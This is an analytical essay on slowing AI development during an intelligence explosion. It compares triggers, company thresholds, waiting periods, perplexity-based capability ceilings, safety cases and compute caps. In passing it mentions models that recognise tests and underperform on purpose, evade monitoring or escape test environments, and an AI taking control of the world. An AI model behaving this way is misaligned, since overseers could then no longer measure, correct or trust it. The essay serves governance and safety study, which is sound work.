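The same total delay can be more useful at one level of AI ability than at another, and Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about which. In Gan's model, safety work is concentrated at the start of the takeoff because knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that follows. Bostrom would hurry to human-level AI and pause there. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk a year until researchers have the real system to study. It then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% for a further year, before slowing again. If human-level AI is five years away by default and the initial risk is 20%, the best course is to reach it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, because that is how long the fast progress lasts.

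Gan and Bostrom disagree because they make different assumptions about learning from safety work. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety work teaches researchers as much at the start of the takeoff as at the end, and the lessons remain just as useful for stronger models. Doing more of the safety work late could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over that period. Bostrom assumes a much larger increase but has no measurements to support it.

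The two models differ less than they seem to, because Gan's takeoff starts only once AI has fully automated coding, which had not happened by late 2026. In both models, it is therefore better to make the main safety effort after AI can do much of the research. The case for waiting until then is stronger if AI can do safety research as well as capability research, because a month of delay would then yield much more safety work than humans could do in a month.

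### Whether AI can use the time well

AI agents are already useful for safety problems that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents devised training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

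This is good evidence that a pause could produce a lot of work on known failures, but weaker evidence about the failures that worry Lifland most. No benchmark exists for problems nobody has noticed, and a much more capable model might behave well on a deception benchmark because it recognised the test.

Somebody also has to decide which safety research is worth doing, and AI is not yet good at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had compared. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. Another human would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

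AI agents have a similar weakness outside safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave them a research field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers the field published in 2026. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions researchers were pursuing, but much worse at turning them into approaches likely to succeed. When experts reviewed the work without knowing who had written it, the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that the agents weren't usually departing from the field because they had better ideas.

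Capability research depends less on this kind of judgement, because a higher score there usually means a better model. If a company slowed down without moving its agents to safety work, capabilities might therefore still advance faster than safety.

For now, AI could make a pause of a few months much more productive for problems whose solutions can be scored reliably. But that gives little reason to think a year could replace the many years Lifland wants, because people still have to choose the problems and judge whether a solution would work on a system nobody has built.

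## Defining the point at which slowing begins

A company or government that plans to slow down later needs a trigger, a measurable condition that brings the slowdown or pause into force. If the slowdown starts too early, it gives up progress for little safety, and people take the next alarm less seriously. If it starts too late, research may already be moving faster than anyone can check. The trigger also has to be hard to dispute, because the people who must act on it will often have a lot to lose by slowing down.

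### What a trigger can measure

One option is to compare a model's results on research tasks with those of human experts. Such tests can give early warning, because a model may have an ability for some time before a company reorganises its research to use it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It ranks research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to directing a whole research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so the clearest evidence might arrive only shortly before full automation. Test scores are also easy to manipulate. A company that wants to avoid triggering a slowdown can test its model with poor tools, and a model that recognises the test might underperform on purpose.

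The share of research work done by AI reflects what happens inside a company, but it usually rises only after the model has proved useful. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If all days count equally, AI does 75% of the work. That doesn't mean research is going four times as fast, because the agents may be doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A company could also lower its reported AI share by counting every task a person approves as human work. Toner and colleagues suggest more informative measures, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how many improvements would earn an AI first authorship.

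A trigger based on the speed-up of progress is closer to the actual danger. Developers can measure the speed-up by tracking how quickly they need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. This measure gives no warning before the acceleration begins, and the result depends on the tests and the earlier period the company chooses for comparison. A company could also delay recording an improvement until after the measurement.

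Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, and a developer knows it roughly before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds of this kind, but the company's own safety policy does not depend on them. Compute is a poor trigger for a software-driven explosion, in which models improve without more compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained just under the limit in two years will match one trained today with nine times the compute. A developer can also stay under the limit by moving computing power from training to experiments.

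A panel can consider evidence that nobody thought to include in a formula. Under one plan for an international convention, leading experts would decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment and macroeconomic data. The plan has no numerical threshold. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for a month if the experts decided that an explosion had begun, and other countries that paused would help draft treaties during that month. The panel would have to act before any country was far more powerful than the rest, but late enough for political leaders to see that an explosion might be near. Governments could lobby the panel or dispute its membership, and a month's pause would achieve little if the explosion took only weeks.

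Companies already rely on judgement of this kind. In August, OpenAI used test results and expert assessments to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. A two-week delay is short at today's pace, but if research were going ten times faster, it would contain twenty weeks of today's progress. Automated research is even harder to judge. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

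### The thresholds in use

Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note for AI companies, contains the most detailed proposal for a trigger. It defines a dangerous level of acceleration and a lower warning level, at which a company should pause unless it has strong protections in place. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has a threshold for automated AI research, as does OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind set its own thresholds in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Clymer, Duan and colleagues propose two more in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), but call them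 "communication tools, not triggers for action".

| Source | Threshold | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, danger level | AI could make software progress three times as fast | 2020–23 |
| Davidson, warning level | Three years of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI; or one year in six months, very probably because of AI; or AI can do many research tasks on its own | 2020–23 |
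| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or overall AI capabilities improve at double the rate, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman AI research scientist; or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
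| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates substantially; or a model could automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Historical rates |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | Giving up AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers | The company's current staff |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | AI could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people | The current frontier |

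Davidson estimates that AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of research tasks to triple the pace of software progress. If the computing power needed for training normally halves every year, it would then halve every four months. Software alone would give an eightfold gain in a year, which Davidson compares to the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In case the acceleration is too sudden to measure, Davidson would also test each new model on perhaps ten research tasks. A model that could not do five of them without help would be very unlikely to speed up research threefold. If a model passed but the company doubted it would make much difference, it could pause and let a few employees try the model in a randomised trial.

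Anthropic's threshold requires more acceleration than Davidson's warning level, although both involve a doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of gains into one, for a combined gain of 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, equal to three years of progress at its usual pace. In this example, Anthropic's threshold would be reached only at Davidson's danger level, when a company following Davidson's advice would already have paused.

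Anthropic has also had trouble defining its threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant progress in overall capabilities. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution. But if they stopped, the acceleration could come suddenly.

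OpenAI's fivefold threshold permits much more acceleration. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, estimates that a company could make about three years' worth of progress before meeting it. At five times the normal pace, that would take about seven months. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined "several months" or what counts as a generation of improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in its GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside evaluator assessed.

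The post instead proposes halting development when a model's METR time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. This threshold would be harder for a company to manipulate, but it is still imprecise. Fist and colleagues cite a trend in which the horizon doubles about every seven months. If that continued, an estimate off by a factor of two would move the halt by about seven months.

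### Noticing a doubling in time

Suppose a company's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. In a normal quarter, efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.32. If automated research doubles the pace, the factor is about 1.73. The company has to tell these apart using estimates that depend on which models and tests it compares.

The table assumes that each measurement is typically off by about 20%, and that the company measures once at the start and once at the end. The company raises the alarm if the measured gain is proportionally closer to the gain expected at double pace than to the gain expected at normal pace.

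| Time between measurements | Gain at normal pace | Gain at double pace | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.32× | 1.73× | 31% |
| 6 months | 1.73× | 3× | 17% |
| 12 months | 3× | 9× | 3% |
| 18 months | 5.2× | 27× | Under 1% |

With quarterly measurements, the company would raise a false alarm in nearly a third of normal quarters and miss nearly a third of the quarters in which progress had doubled. If it waited a year, it would rarely be wrong, but at double pace it would have made two years' worth of normal progress by then. Measuring more often would help if the errors were independent, but not if every measurement relied on the same misleading benchmark.

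The delay matters more if the pace keeps rising. Suppose the pace doubles smoothly once a year. Davidson's 18-month test averages the current pace with the slower months before it, so by the time the average has doubled, the current pace is about 3.2 times normal and the company has already passed the danger level. The six-month test would be met when the pace was about 2.4 times normal, leaving roughly four months to act. Measuring every two months, as Davidson recommends, could use up half of that time, and the company would still have to establish that AI was the cause. If the pace doubled every three months, even the six-month test would be met too late.

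A trigger based only on measured speed is likely to fail in the sudden explosions that people most want to prevent. Adding a test of research ability helps, because a company can run it before putting the model to work. An early, unreliable signal could also trigger a mild response, such as closer monitoring, while a long pause would require stronger evidence. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements.

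OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This would reduce the need to detect a threshold, because developers would have to justify going ahead each time, whether or not anyone had noticed an acceleration.

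### What current measurements show

Better measurements may not settle in advance whether an explosion is coming. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting a plateau could see limited general intelligence, while the others blamed poor software tools that developers would soon improve. When AI automated more research tasks, people expecting rapid progress thought this would speed up the automation of the rest. The others thought the first tasks automated were unusually easy to specify and score, so progress on them only brought the next obstacle closer.

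This disagreement is a problem for any trigger that includes a forecast. Anthropic's second condition requires both a doubling and a judgement that the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration, so two people could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

The measurements also conflict. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, faster trend, as Fist and colleagues noted in August, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no speed-up. A trigger tied to Anthropic's benchmarks could therefore be met while one tied to Epoch's index was not, so an agreement would have to name its measure in advance.

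METR's November estimate for Anthropic ranges from almost no acceleration to just under three times the earlier pace, which is too wide to establish whether the company has reached its threshold. The estimate also covers only well-defined tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities.

### Agreeing on a response beforehand

Fist and colleagues recommend an if-then design to the US government, because people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming can still agree on what to do if it starts. In their version of pacing, chips and staff would shift to safer or more useful work once automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

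The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing centre, would draw up the guidelines with companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would specify how much human oversight automated research needs, which kinds of research are less risky, and how to move resources without ruining the companies. Fist and colleagues don't want anyone to commit to a particular set of guidelines yet. They think the main benefit would come from government and industry planning together for the aftermath of an explosive jump in capabilities.

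The threshold could be a rate of improvement on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. It could also be a specific danger, such as an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, helps make an effective biological weapon with cheap equipment, or causes a certain amount of harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Fist and colleagues offer these as examples and do not specify numbers. Crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources. This protects against false alarms, but it adds the time officials take to decide to the delay in detecting the change.

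For several companies to act on the same threshold, they also need a measure they can compare. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not proposed an exact threshold. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but the companies would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of training. Perplexity could also miss much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at research without making it better at predicting text.

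## Waiting periods and capability ceilings

When AI research crosses a trigger, the resulting rule can limit how fast abilities rise or how high they go. Amodei favours limiting speed with a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop stronger ones. OpenAI favours capability ceilings, levels of ability that no model may exceed until stated conditions hold.

### Limiting speed or limiting level

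A waiting period sets a minimum time between building a model and benefiting from the research it does. Capabilities can keep rising without limit as long as developers wait the required time. A capability ceiling limits how capable models can be. Companies can keep selling their existing models, and researchers can study them for as long as they like, but no stronger model appears until someone raises the ceiling.

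Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous, so setting a capability ceiling requires a guess. Suppose the danger begins at one of the next ten steps in capability, each equally likely. A ceiling that allows four more steps avoids the danger in six cases out of ten and fails to in the other four. A lower ceiling is safer but gives up more of the benefits. A waiting period doesn't require guessing where the danger begins, but it doesn't stop developers from reaching the dangerous level. It gives people the same few weeks or months after every step to notice a problem, which helps only if the danger becomes visible in that time and somebody then decides to stop.

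### Sixty to ninety days

Amodei proposes the waiting period in his November outline for legislation as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. Full self-improvement, which no person would direct or understand, is at the other end. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between them.

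The rule, as quoted by Häggström, applies to any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use such a model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially. The rule restricts only this use, so the developer could still test the model, use it for safety research and, unless another law prevented it, sell it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

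If a waiting period applied only to models significantly better than their predecessors, a developer could avoid it by improving its model slightly every week and arguing that no version was significantly better than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait.

The rule also needs a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wrote one for caps on research computing power. They wanted a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They chose to count too much as capability research rather than too little, but treated work that uses little computing power as negligible. That exemption makes sense for a cap, but it would create a loophole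 in a waiting period. A new model might suggest a better training algorithm in an afternoon on a handful of chips, and the wait should delay that kind of help.

Selling the model during the wait would create another gap, because some customers would be AI developers. The seller would have to detect and refuse requests for help with AI research, or the regulator would have to police the customers too.

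### Why older models shorten the delay

A waiting period interrupts the feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Suppose a developer needs six months to build the first new generation of its model, three months for the second, and half as long again for each one after that, because each model does research twice as fast as its predecessor. The times add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12), so infinitely many generations would fit into the first year. People fear this pattern of acceleration, although no real company could sustain it indefinitely, since experiments and training runs take some minimum time.

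Suppose that all research stops for 60 days after each generation of models. A new generation can then appear at most every two months, however fast the models become. Only two generations are finished in the first 12 months, and the sixth arrives after almost 22 months.

A real developer would keep working during the wait by using the previous model, which had already completed its own. In the example, the original model spends the first 60-day wait on the second generation and completes a third of the work. The new model then takes over and finishes the rest in two months. The second generation arrives after ten months, one month late instead of two.

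The table gives the number of months until each generation is ready.

| Generation | No wait | 60-day wait, research stops | 60-day wait, older models keep working | 14-day wait, older models keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 21.8 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 13.5 |

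If older models continue the research during the 60-day wait, the sixth generation is delayed by about four months, compared with ten months if research stops. From the fourth generation on, the older models are fast enough to finish a new model before its immediate predecessor's wait ends. The pace keeps rising, but the wait still prevents endless generations in a finite time because no research can use a model less than two months old.

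The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay with a much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on what Lifland calls generous assumptions, that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks.

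So the delay is roughly one waiting period by the time AI research is fully automated, and no more than about two waiting periods by the later milestone. The delay probably grows because more generations have passed by the later milestone and AI is doing all of the research.

Lifland thinks waiting periods are promising but wants them to be longer. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a wait of about seven months would delay the automation of white-collar work by a year. The wait needed is probably longer, since waiting also gives older models more time to do the work. Even a one-year delay is far shorter than the many years Lifland considers necessary.

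Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a long wait would also create an overhang, because the developer would already own a better model than the one doing its research. If the developer broke the rule, or the law lapsed, it could switch to the better model the same day.

### Six waits of fourteen days

Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. This total assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits, and Häggström warns that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

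The real delay would probably be even smaller. In the example above, a 14-day wait delays the sixth generation by about five weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimates a four-week delay for its later milestone. Häggström's method overstates the effect of the longer legal period in much the same way. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, but the modelled delay is 3.5 to 5 months.

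Häggström is therefore right that the delay is short, but it matters more than the total suggests because most of it comes when progress is fastest. Two weeks make little difference to a generation that takes six months. In the example, the fifth and sixth generations together take 17 days without a wait and about 30 with one, which nearly doubles the time for checks when that time is shortest. Thirteen extra days would be enough to run more tests, but not to develop a new alignment method.

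His deeper complaint is that a few weeks is very little compared with giving up building something that might kill everyone, which Amodei could also do. Lifland also wants a pause in AI research, but still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique. A company that tries a short wait will at least learn which of its teams depend on the newest model and how people get round the rule.

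### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment. OpenAI sees this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's.

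*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, quotes the two principles of OpenAI's proposal. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI wants all the leading companies to adopt the same limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

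But as Constantin notes, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to a company that broke it. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That criticism is too harsh on the principle, because a company that admitted it could no longer monitor its models would have to stop. But it is fair to the proposal as it stands, which lets each company decide for itself whether its monitoring is good enough. OpenAI has left this kind of gap before. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed the company's governance framework in June and found that it covered overriding state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on.

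### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI has suggested using perplexity scores for shared thresholds. A model processes text it has not seen before, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers average −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss when the model has finished only its first stage of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity.

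A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a vast amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a good predictor needs to store only what it failed to predict. On this view, perplexity tracks the source of a model's abilities rather than what developers have done with it, which is what tests of particular skills track. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model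 IQ".

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI calculates these scores per token with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models assign to the correct token has risen from 37% to 47%, and it would be about 50% in the range where Pachocki expects those further abilities.

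The measure also has practical advantages. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss, and developers can use it early. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

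Pachocki suggests that developers adopt shared limits on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

### What perplexity leaves out

Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes: scores are hard to compare between companies, they are not tied to evaluations that someone could act on, they don't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

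Comparison is difficult because companies tokenize text differently and train on different data. Even OpenAI's own curve may be affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts, and some evidence from open-weight models supports this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, corrected for differences in tokenization and found that testing on web pages, computer code or a mixture made little difference.

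The detachment from evaluations is harder to fix. No one can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model can break out of a test environment. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A developer choosing a ceiling therefore has to guess which abilities would appear just beyond it.

That guess is even less reliable because the minimum possible log-perplexity is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above zero. If the minimum is 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 covers more than a third of the remaining distance. If it is 0.30, the same improvement covers about an eighth. Equal improvements in the score also do not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction scores to human reaction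 times, which are related to intelligence, but not linearly.

The unknown minimum and the detachment from evaluations make it hard to know when to apply a limit, but neither worries Larsen and colleagues much, because they think AI should slow down now in any case. This answer works for a freeze at today's level but not for OpenAI's series of rising limits, which would require someone to choose each new number.

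### Progress after pretraining

The most serious of the four weaknesses is that perplexity does not reflect gains from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

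Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in between came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A freeze on perplexity in 2023 would have prevented almost none of it. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a freeze would have more effect today.

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve without better pretraining, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's benchmark index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress without better pretraining was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

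If that applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a gain that now takes a year would take a little under two. That would be a much larger slowdown than a 60-day wait produces. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, especially once a limit has made work after pretraining the only way to improve. Companies would then move their chips and best researchers to that work, which would probably speed it up.

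Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely build even smarter AI without crossing the perplexity limit, in which case the intelligence explosion would continue.

Moving effort to reinforcement learning may also make models less safe. Kaplan argues that this stage carries a greater risk of AI departing from what its developers intend, 凤凰网科技 reports. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on the stage they find harder to control. This is a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit, though Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it would have to obey whatever measure the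 companies adopted.

### Gaming the score and saving up ideas

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse than it is. Their extreme example is a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it is hardly less useful.

An auditor would notice that, but a developer could easily construct subtler versions. Suppose a model has a true log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer makes it assign one in every hundred correct tokens a probability about 22,000 times lower than it should. Each of those tokens adds 10 to the total, so the average rises to 0.80. On OpenAI's scale, the model would appear weaker than the one that first produced groundbreaking mathematics. Kaplan thinks companies could avoid a limit this way at almost no cost.

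Auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly retrain a suspicious model to see whether hidden ability returned. They would also have to judge honest changes that could worsen the perplexity score, such as a company starting to train its models to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it at least gives auditors a number to check.

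Their other main concern is an overhang of ideas, because a ceiling on pretrained models does not stop research into better ways of training them. Once the limit rose, or if a company broke it, models could become nearly as capable as they would have been without it. The unused algorithms could also leak to a rival that had never accepted the limit. Lorica reports that Kaplan similarly says companies could spend the time finding better ways to train.

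A sudden jump may never come if regulators raise the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit as long as a reasonable third party applies it, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan would track three other measures alongside pretraining loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan sees these as compatible with Amodei's waiting period. They could help settle which models count as significantly more capable and so have to wait. A ceiling on overall ability would also cover gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture, but developers could measure those gains only after training had produced them.

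### Making the next step depend on a safety case

A regulator could instead require a safety case before each step, without setting a date or a capability level in advance. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that training or using the next model was acceptably safe, and would wait for as long as that took. OpenAI's second principle works like this. Under Amodei's outline, companies would also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block them if the risk was unacceptable.

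Requiring developers to show that they understand a model before they proceed is attractive because it stops those who don't, while delaying those with good evidence only a little. Under a ceiling or a waiting period, however, a developer can comply fully and still know very little about its own model.

But somebody has to judge the argument, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. For now, Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that goes to AI research.

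Existing reports show how hard this is to judge. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Someone with only the published text would have had to take much of the argument on trust. METR also asked the company more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.

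Repeated reviews also increase the chance of approving an unsafe model. Suppose reviewers approve one in five unsafe models. If six generations in a row are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that reviewers approve at least one is about 74%. They could reduce that chance by demanding much stronger evidence, but they would then reject more safe models, and a standard that no model could meet would amount to a halt.

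A fast explosion would make all of this harder, because reviewers would have almost no time. In the earlier example, the sixth generation takes less than six days to build without a waiting period. A 60-day wait would give reviewers more time with each model, and they could ask the agency in Amodei's proposal to extend it if the evidence was poor. They would still need to work faster and faster, because older models would continue the research, and three models would be waiting for a decision by the time the sixth generation was ready.

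## Caps on the computing power used for AI research

A government that doubts its ability to judge safety cases could instead ration the computing power that developers use to make stronger models. It could limit the compute used to train any single model, the total computing power a company or country has for any purpose, or only the compute a developer uses for capability research. This last limit, a research-compute cap, covers training, experiments and AI systems doing research, and leaves the rest of the developer's compute for customers and safety work.

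### Limits on training runs and on total chips

The thresholds in European and Californian law use training compute to pick out models for extra scrutiny. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* lists similar bills in New York and Michigan, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that such thresholds are one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models. A ceiling on training compute is harder to make effective, because it has to keep models below a certain level of ability, and better algorithms keep raising what a developer can do with the same compute.

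If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a regulator who wants to hold AI capabilities constant has to cut the limit on computing power by two thirds every year. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would fall to under 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. Each cut would also restrict smaller developers who had never been near the old limit.

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of new models above such a threshold will rise by a larger amount each year. If the threshold were instead set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, the count would stay at about 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. Regulators could manage that workload, but a threshold that rises with the largest run doesn't limit how large runs can become.

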